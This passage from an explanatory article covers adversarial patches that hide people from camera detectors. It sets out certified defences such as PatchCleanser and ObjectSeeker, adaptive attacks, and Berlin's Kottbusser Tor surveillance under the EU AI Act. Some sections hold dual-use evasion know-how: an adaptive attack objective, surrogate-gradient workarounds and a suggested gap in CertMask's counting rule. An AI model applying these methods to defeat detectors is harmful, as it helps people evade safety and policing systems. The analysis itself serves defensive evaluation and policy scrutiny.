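The team also took 540 frames of 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres. The defences were weakest when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, where scores were 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than many of its rivals in these tests because it tended to mistake people for patches. Painting over people can hide them from the detector, as an attacker's patch would, even when nobody is attacking.

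### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in the attacker's objective. Against software that looks for patches, the attacker can minimise

L = L_hide + μ · L_found

where L_hide is small when the detector misses the person, L_found is small when the defence overlooks the patch, and μ sets the balance. Zheng and colleagues report that such attacks easily bypassed SAC. LGS was also easy to bypass, because the attacker only had to make the patch smoother. The KU Leuven objective already contained a smoothness term.

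PAD held up much better. The researchers attribute this to its segmentation model, which is so complex that an attacker struggles to compute useful gradients through it. That is a weak reason for confidence. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences against small changes across the whole picture and found that seven relied on gradients that were hard to compute or use. Attacks that worked around this defeated six completely and the other partly. An attacker might do the same to PAD, for instance by computing gradients through a simpler model that behaves similarly.

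Two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, detect unusually dense visual information and unusually strong responses inside the network, which patches seem to need. A patch that avoids these features also becomes a weaker attack, so Zheng and colleagues count both defences as relatively robust. But their protection was modest to begin with, with average scores of 58.9 and 56.7. *IAP* (2025) reports high success rates against six patch defences, including SAC and Jedi, on image classifiers.

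### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

A certified defence doesn't depend on guessing what the next attack will look like. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is one that works with any image classifier. It slides a blank mask across the picture instead of looking for the patch, so that at least one position covers the patch completely, wherever it is.

For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the area, the standard version uses six mask positions in each direction, or 36 in all. The formulas for the step s between positions and the mask width m give

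s = ⌈(224 − 32 + 1) / 6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 fits under the first, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second.

The classifier labels all 36 masked pictures. If the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the picture's label never changes, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

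Suppose the correct label is "person", the patch makes the classifier answer "bench", and only mask 15 covers the patch. Suppose too that, on the picture without the patch, the classifier answers "person" under every pair of masks. The attacker then has three ways to get a wrong label accepted, and all of them fail:

- All 36 pictures could say "bench". But mask 15 removes the patch, so that picture says "person".
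- A wrong minority label could pass the second round. Say mask 3 gives "dog". Adding mask 15 removes the patch and gives "person", so the labels disagree and PatchCleanser rejects "dog".
- The wrong label could win as the majority. But "person" is then a minority label under mask 15, and it passes the second round because the patch is gone, so PatchCleanser returns "person" first.

Certifying a picture therefore only requires checking that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) counts each pair once and includes each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that makes 36 single maskings and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, or 666 in all. The check uses the clean picture and needs no simulated attack.

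These are the results for the ViT classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass the check.

| Patch size, share of the picture | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | 84.8% | |
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | over 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | over 80% | 20.5% |

The defence lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point for patches covering up to 2% of the image. When the classifier had only ten labels to choose from, certified accuracy for a 2% patch rose to 96.4%, so a classifier with a short list of labels may be much easier to protect.

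The certificate applies only to labelled test pictures, because the check needs the correct answer. A certified accuracy of 62.1% means that, for 62.1% of those pictures, no permitted patch can change the correct result. A guard can't use that figure to tell whether a particular live frame would have passed the check. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certifying pictures that already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them.

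The guarantee also depends on the assumed patch size. In the example, neither of the first two masks fully covers a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32, so one extra pixel invalidates the proof. Overestimating the size is safer. Xiang and colleagues found that assuming a patch four times the true area lowered certified accuracy but barely affected ordinary accuracy.

Allowing more patches or more shapes also lowers certified accuracy. On a sample of 500 pictures, it fell from 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture to 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1%, instead of only a square, lowered it from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certifying against two patches also requires the correct answer under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 66,711 maskings, compared with 666 for one patch.

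### Attempts to improve on it

Training the classifier on masked pictures, as in the 2026 traffic-sign paper, leaves the proof unchanged and should help more pictures pass the check, because the classifier learns to classify pictures with missing regions.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use one round of masking instead of PatchCleanser's two. They arrange the masks so that k of them cover each possible patch position. If the classifier gives the masked pictures different labels and one label appears exactly k times, the software returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number.

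But CertMask's counting rule, as described, seems to leave a gap. Suppose k is 2 and the two masks that cover the patch both give "person". An attacker might design the patch so that a third picture, in which the patch is still partly visible, also gives "person". That label then appears three times, so no label appears exactly twice unless the attacker arranges it. The software therefore returns the majority label, which the attacker controls. PatchCleanser's second round rules out this kind of manipulation. Someone should test CertMask against an attack on its counting rule before an operator relies on its certificates.

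### From one label to many boxes

PatchCleanser can't protect a detector directly, because a detector returns a list of boxes instead of one label. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to hiding attacks. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, each with a different side of the line blacked out. The detector then analyses all 120 masked copies and the original.

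If a patch lies entirely to the left of a line, blacking out everything left of the line removes it. This works for a patch of any shape or size, so the operator doesn't have to guess the size in advance. If an intruder wears a patch on his chest, blacking out everything below a line just above the patch leaves his head and shoulders visible, and the detector may recognise a person from those alone.

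The same person may appear in dozens of masked pictures, so the software has to remove duplicate boxes. It discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box with the same label from the original picture. It then merges any remaining boxes that are similar.

An attacker could try to exploit this step by planting a false "person" box that absorbs the real one. The certificate allows for that. It requires a box b from a masked picture without the patch that satisfies

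0.6 × (area of b) − (area of b outside the person) > 0

Suppose b covers 1,000 pixels, 150 of them outside the person. The left-hand side is 600 − 150 = 450. If a box from the original picture absorbs b, it must contain more than 600 of b's pixels. At most 150 of those are outside the person, so more than 450 are on the person. Whether b or the box that absorbs it remains, the detector still reports a person there.

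For a certified object, the output therefore always includes a box with the correct label that covers at least part of the object. The box may be far too large, even filling the whole picture. This guarantee is enough for a rule that alerts on any person in view, but not for a tracker or a rule that depends on which side of the fence the person is on. A variant also certifies the box's position, but only when the patch is far from the object.

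### Where the patch is matters most

The table shows ObjectSeeker's results for one square patch covering 1% of the picture. Ordinary accuracy is average precision without an attack. The last three columns show the share of all objects that have a certificate, at settings where the detector finds 80% of objects in VOC's clean photographs and 60% in COCO's. "Far" means a gap of more than 10% of the picture's width and height.

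| Photographs and detector | Ordinary accuracy, without → with the defence | Patch far from the object | Patch near it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone | 93.9 → 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone | 69.6 → 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

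A patterned shirt puts the patch on the person, where the guarantee is weakest. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence for detectors, did even worse, at 2% to 12% for patches on the object. It also raised false alerts on up to 5.2% of clean pictures. At 25 frames a second, the highest rate would produce more than one false alert a second.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring the patch as a share of the picture. With the full-HD camera from the earlier distance example, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills less than 1% of the frame beyond about 6 metres. A patch covering 1% of the frame could then hide the whole person, and no detector could find them. The real KU Leuven square would cover only 0.07% of the frame at 10 metres, but it covers about 19% of the person at any distance. An operator could learn more by certifying against a patch that covers a fixed share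 of the person.

The certificate does not apply to clothing that covers the whole body, because masking the pattern also masks the wearer. In a test with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches could be on them. That figure is provisional because the team checked only 200 pictures and a small fraction of the possible patch positions. ObjectSeeker also does not protect against false-object attacks.

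Certificates give only a minimum level of protection, so a defence often works on objects it cannot certify. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one widely used attack, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's score for finding people from 32.2 to 69.2, and NutNet, which has no proof of robustness, raised it to 87.4. NutNet is the better choice if future attackers use patches like those in the benchmark. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers fewer people, but it also holds against attackers who know how the defence works.

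### The cost of running it on video

PatchCleanser processed about 1.5 pictures a second with 36 masks. Using fewer masks raised that to almost 13 but lowered certified accuracy from about 62% to 44%. ObjectSeeker can reach 25 frames a second, enough for live video, with eight graphics processors and shortcuts such as smaller input pictures. Running it at that speed on 500 cameras would take 4,000 processors.

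Both Princeton teams suggest checking only some frames. Checking one frame a second would cut the 4,000 processors to 160. That could suit the storage yard, where the alert goes off only if someone stays inside the fence for more than two seconds, so the software would check at least two frames of any intruder who triggers it. But these speeds come from tests on separate pictures. Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches weren't continuous video either, so neither set of results shows how long a defended system would fail to detect someone walking past.

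### GARD and the tools for testing defences

Results like these are hard to compare unless researchers use the same attacks and pictures. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. When announcing it, DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance.

GARD's main public legacy is a set of testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers test defences against known attacks in different scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also lists the APRICOT photographs of printed patches and a set of training materials from Google Research. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA has passed defensive technology from the programme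 to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The released tools don't establish which defence works. A testbed of known attacks can show that a defence fails, but passing the tests is little evidence that it would withstand a patch designed to defeat it. SAC did reasonably well against ordinary patches but failed against adaptive ones.

SAC, PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker, CertMask and the 2025 benchmark all come from universities and research institutes. All five studies tested public models, and none reports results for a camera vendor's product. A buyer who is offered "patch protection" should therefore ask the vendor for results on the actual camera: how many people it misses with the defence on and nobody attacking, how many it misses when testers optimise a patch against the detector and the defence together, and how many frames a second it processes in each test.

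## Berlin's AI cameras and the EU AI Act

The Berlin police do not appear to have published any such results for the system they started running in November 2026. It has 30 cameras at 15 places around Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in the Kreuzberg district, and software that looks for violence and for people lying on the ground. Only two other German cities, Mannheim and Hamburg, had police systems of this kind, according to *Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum* (Meier, 2026). EU law may eventually require evidence that such software withstands deliberate deception, depending on how the law classifies software that recognises what people do without identifying them.

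### From a punch to a patrol

The legal basis is section 24e of Berlin's police act, which the city's parliament added in December 2025, according to the interior department's report to parliament (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025*, 2026). It allows automated recognition of behaviour at places with high crime rates. The law rules out remote biometric identification and automatically triggered official measures, according to the transcript of a June committee hearing (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). The Green and Left parties have challenged the law in Berlin's constitutional court.

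Meier describes software that lays a stick figure over each person, converts the figure's movements into numbers and compares them with training examples. According to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor*, the police say it reacts to punches, kicks and people on the ground. taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg* also lists drawing a knife as a trigger, which the other reports don't mention. The software doesn't look for drug dealing or theft. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten*, an article on the news site Netzpolitik, reports that 461 of about 3,400 offences at Kottbusser Tor in 2025 were assaults, or about one in seven.

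The monitors in the police station above the square stay dark until the software raises an alert. A signal then sounds, a screen shows the live picture, and one of 20 trained officers decides whether to send a patrol. The screen then goes dark again. The police delete recordings after 30 days, or 28 according to Meier, unless they need them as evidence.

The dark screens protect the privacy of passers-by, but they also make officers unlikely to notice a fight the software misses. The police say the software doesn't register clothing, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Wann die KI-Videoüberwachung am Kottbusser Tor in Berlin startet*. But it has to find a person in the picture before it can draw the stick figure, and a hiding attack using patterned clothes might work at that step. The victim would still be visible, however, and could trigger the other kind of alert by falling to the ground.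 Causing a false alarm doesn't require a pattern. When the police presented the system to the press, two actors set it off by pretending to fight.

Oliver Türpe, the police's chief digital officer, told the hearing that the cameras use dedicated lines and the police's own data centre, separate from the internet. That separation makes it harder for an outsider to edit the video, but does not affect what people wear in front of a camera. Nobody at the hearing asked about deliberate deception.

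### What the police have tested

The supplier is Staige One, a company from Essen whose largest shareholder is the IT firm Adesso. The cameras are two models made by the Swedish company Axis, according to another Netzpolitik article, *Jetzt beginnt die automatisierte Überwachung*. Koebler reports that the police won't say which algorithm the software uses. The underground operator's AI cameras at the same station belong to a separate system that monitors tunnels and tracks, according to The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras*.

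The system went live with a four-week trial. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* reports that the trial was meant to check whether the system works and stays stable in daily use, not whether it is useful. Meier writes that the parties negotiating Berlin's next government plan to have the police evaluate it in 2028.

Critics point to Hamburg, where a similar system produced 1,140 alerts during its evaluation, only 11 of them relevant to the police. Botta, Kammerer and colleagues (2026) cite these figures from the Hamburg government in *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)*. Press reports give about 1,400 alerts, and on either count about 99% were irrelevant. The software also missed a brawl, according to taz. But Hamburg was testing different software, developed for Mannheim, so its error rates don't predict Berlin's. Markus van Stegen,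 who leads the Berlin project, says he is convinced that his system won't produce 1,400 alerts.

Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the hearing that, according to press reports, Berlin wanted at least three in four alerts to be real. He doubted that any current system could achieve this in a busy square. His figures for Alexanderplatz were close to 100,000 harmless scenes and 100 real incidents a day. At those rates, even software that detected every incident could raise only 33 false alerts a day and still meet the target, or about one for every 3,000 harmless scenes.

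At Kottbusser Tor the target would be stricter still. Interior senator Iris Spranger speaks of more than 300 physical attacks there in twelve months, and Netzpolitik puts the figure at 461. If the cameras caught all of them, the target would allow 100 to 154 false alerts about violence a year, or one every two to four days across all 30 cameras.

Missed fights are harder to count than false alerts. Türpe said that further training would probably use only events that had triggered an alert, along with the officer's verdict on each. That could teach the software to raise fewer false alerts, but it would provide no examples of fights it had missed. The police could find some by checking whether the software had raised an alert for each assault reported in the past 30 days, if the law allows them to use the recordings this way.

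### Recognising a face and recognising a kick

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which includes matching passers-by against a watchlist, as London's police do. The police may still use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs a basis in national law and approval from a court or independent authority, although in an emergency the police can start first if they request approval within 24 hours.

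The Kottbusser Tor system doesn't compare faces with a database, so this ban doesn't apply to it. But Meier reports that the Federal Criminal Police Office may later run face recognition on footage kept as evidence. The Act treats such searches as high-risk and generally requires approval for them too, except for the first identification of a suspect.

A system can also become high-risk without identifying anyone, if its purpose is on the list in the Act's Annex III. Türpe told the hearing that the Berlin system would probably count as low-risk, because the law rules out face recognition and live biometric identification. He said it would be high-risk at most. The police had not yet finished assessing the actual product. His argument deals with one entry on the list, but at least three others could matter:

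| Entry in Annex III | Reading that includes the cameras | Reading that excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| dispatching emergency services, including police, or setting priorities for them | an alert leads an officer to send a patrol | the officer dispatches the patrol, and the software only points to a scene |
| profiling people while detecting crimes | the software evaluates individuals' behaviour and movements | it classifies a brief movement and builds no profile |
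| recognising emotions or intentions from biometric data | it has to distinguish an attack from a hug or a game | it detects a visible movement, which the Act's recitals exclude |

The dispatch entry seems to provide the strongest case for calling the system high-risk. Police chief Barbara Slowik Meisel says she hopes for faster responses and better deployment of officers, which is close to the list's wording. The police could reply that the Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human decision. That exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the second entry matters even if the first applies.

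Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) takes a stricter view than the police. In a statement on the bill, *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Gesetzentwurf* (2025), the commissioner calls automated behaviour analysis a form of biometric data processing and considers it disproportionate. This matters for data protection law but doesn't settle the question under the AI Act, because a system that processes biometric data is high-risk only if it also has one of the listed purposes.

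### What Article 15 requires, and when

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and security. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their output. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples", the Act's term for inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Such an input can be a patterned jacket as well as an altered video file. The Act doesn't specify how many attacks a system must withstand.

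These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Berlin cameras may have longer, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin. This grace period ends if a system's design changes significantly. Van Stegen says the software could learn to recognise other behaviours, though the police have no plans for this. Such an extension might count as a significant change.

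Even on the stricter reading, the system could run for more than three and a half years before Article 15 applied to it. The police can get the same evidence sooner by demanding it in their contracts. They plan to extend the system to Warschauer Brücke, Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park and could make test results a condition of each extension.

### Evidence that an outsider could check

A vendor's statement that its software is "robust against adversarial examples" means little without details of the tests. For Kottbusser Tor, useful evidence would have four parts:

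| Part | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| stated attacker | someone in printed clothes, designed first without access to the software and then with full access |
| tested conditions | both camera models, day and night, rain, crowds, and the full range of distances the cameras cover |
| measured rates | staged fights missed in ordinary and in patterned clothes, and false alerts per day |
| plan for failures | who inspects a camera whose alerts suddenly stop or multiply, and who watches the live video meanwhile |

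Suppose testers stage 200 fights in ordinary clothes and 200 in patterned ones, and the software misses 20 of the first group and 60 of the second. The miss rates are 10% and 30%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6% to 15% and 24% to 37%. The patterns then raise the miss rate by about 20 percentage points, and the police can decide whether that is acceptable. Actors at the press presentation showed that it is practical to stage a fight in front of these cameras, although 400 fights would take far more work than one.

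European standards are meant to turn Article 15 into specific requirements. Once the European Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard on cybersecurity for AI and another on accuracy and robustness. They fell behind schedule, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026.

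The US agency NIST already offers a detailed vocabulary for attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), which classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Wearing a printed jacket at Kottbusser Tor to make the deployed model's output wrong would be an evasion attack by someone who controls only part of the scene and has no access to the model. A group that staged fights all evening to keep officers busy would be attacking the system's availability instead.

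These categories help a buyer notice which attacks a vendor has left out, but NIST's document sets no pass mark and has no legal force in the EU. The European standards will have legal weight, but they can't help a buyer much until they specify how to test a camera system and what result is good enough.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

The police have disclosed the supplier, the camera models and the behaviours that trigger an alert, but not the AI model, its training data or its error rates. The law doesn't list the behaviours, and *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* reports that they became public only through a parliamentary question from the Greens. At the hearing, Niklas Schrader of the Left party asked whether the city could let everyone see how the system works. Neither the police nor the senator answered him. Slowik Meisel said the police would evaluate the system themselves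 and that a false-alarm rate of 99.9% would cast doubt on its value. Spranger said the city could decide afterwards whether it also needed an outside assessment.

There is a reasonable security argument for keeping the model secret, because a printed patch trained against one detector often works less well on another. Cheng and colleagues avoided most of that loss by training their patch against two detectors. Secrecy therefore hinders an amateur who downloads a single public model more than it hinders a patient attacker.

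Marx wants the police to say where the training and test data came from, how many scenes the software analysed, how many alerts it should have raised and how many incidents it missed. Philipp Knopp, a social scientist who studied the Hamburg trial, said the police there didn't let his team sit with the officers who watch the video. Botta and colleagues think it is unproven that behaviour recognition is reliable enough or reduces violence, and they recommend a scientific evaluation that includes the people affected.

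Outside scrutiny has already shown that the authorities were wrong about video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor. In the summer, Spranger said officers would see only stick figures, but taz reports that she had to admit at the presentation that they see clear video. BlnBDI (2025) found that the older cameras guarding the police station there filmed pedestrians and traffic without a sufficient legal basis.

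Much of what the critics want would be of little use to an attacker:

| Information | Use to an attacker | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|
| the model's parameters | high: allows white-box attacks | low, except to specialists |
| the name of the model | moderate: helps in choosing a similar one | shows which published attacks are relevant |
| miss rates for each camera | high: shows where to go | moderate |
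| overall miss and false-alert rates | low | high: shows whether the system works |
| origin of the training data | moderate: helps in building a substitute model | high: shows who may be missing from it |

The police could publish the overall rates and let independent testers examine the parameters and weak spots under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Act would not require this much openness. It puts high-risk police systems in an EU register, but those it lists under biometrics or law enforcement go into a section closed to the public. The Act lists dispatch systems separately, and the closed section doesn't cover them. So if the cameras count as high-risk because they help to dispatch patrols, their entry should be public.
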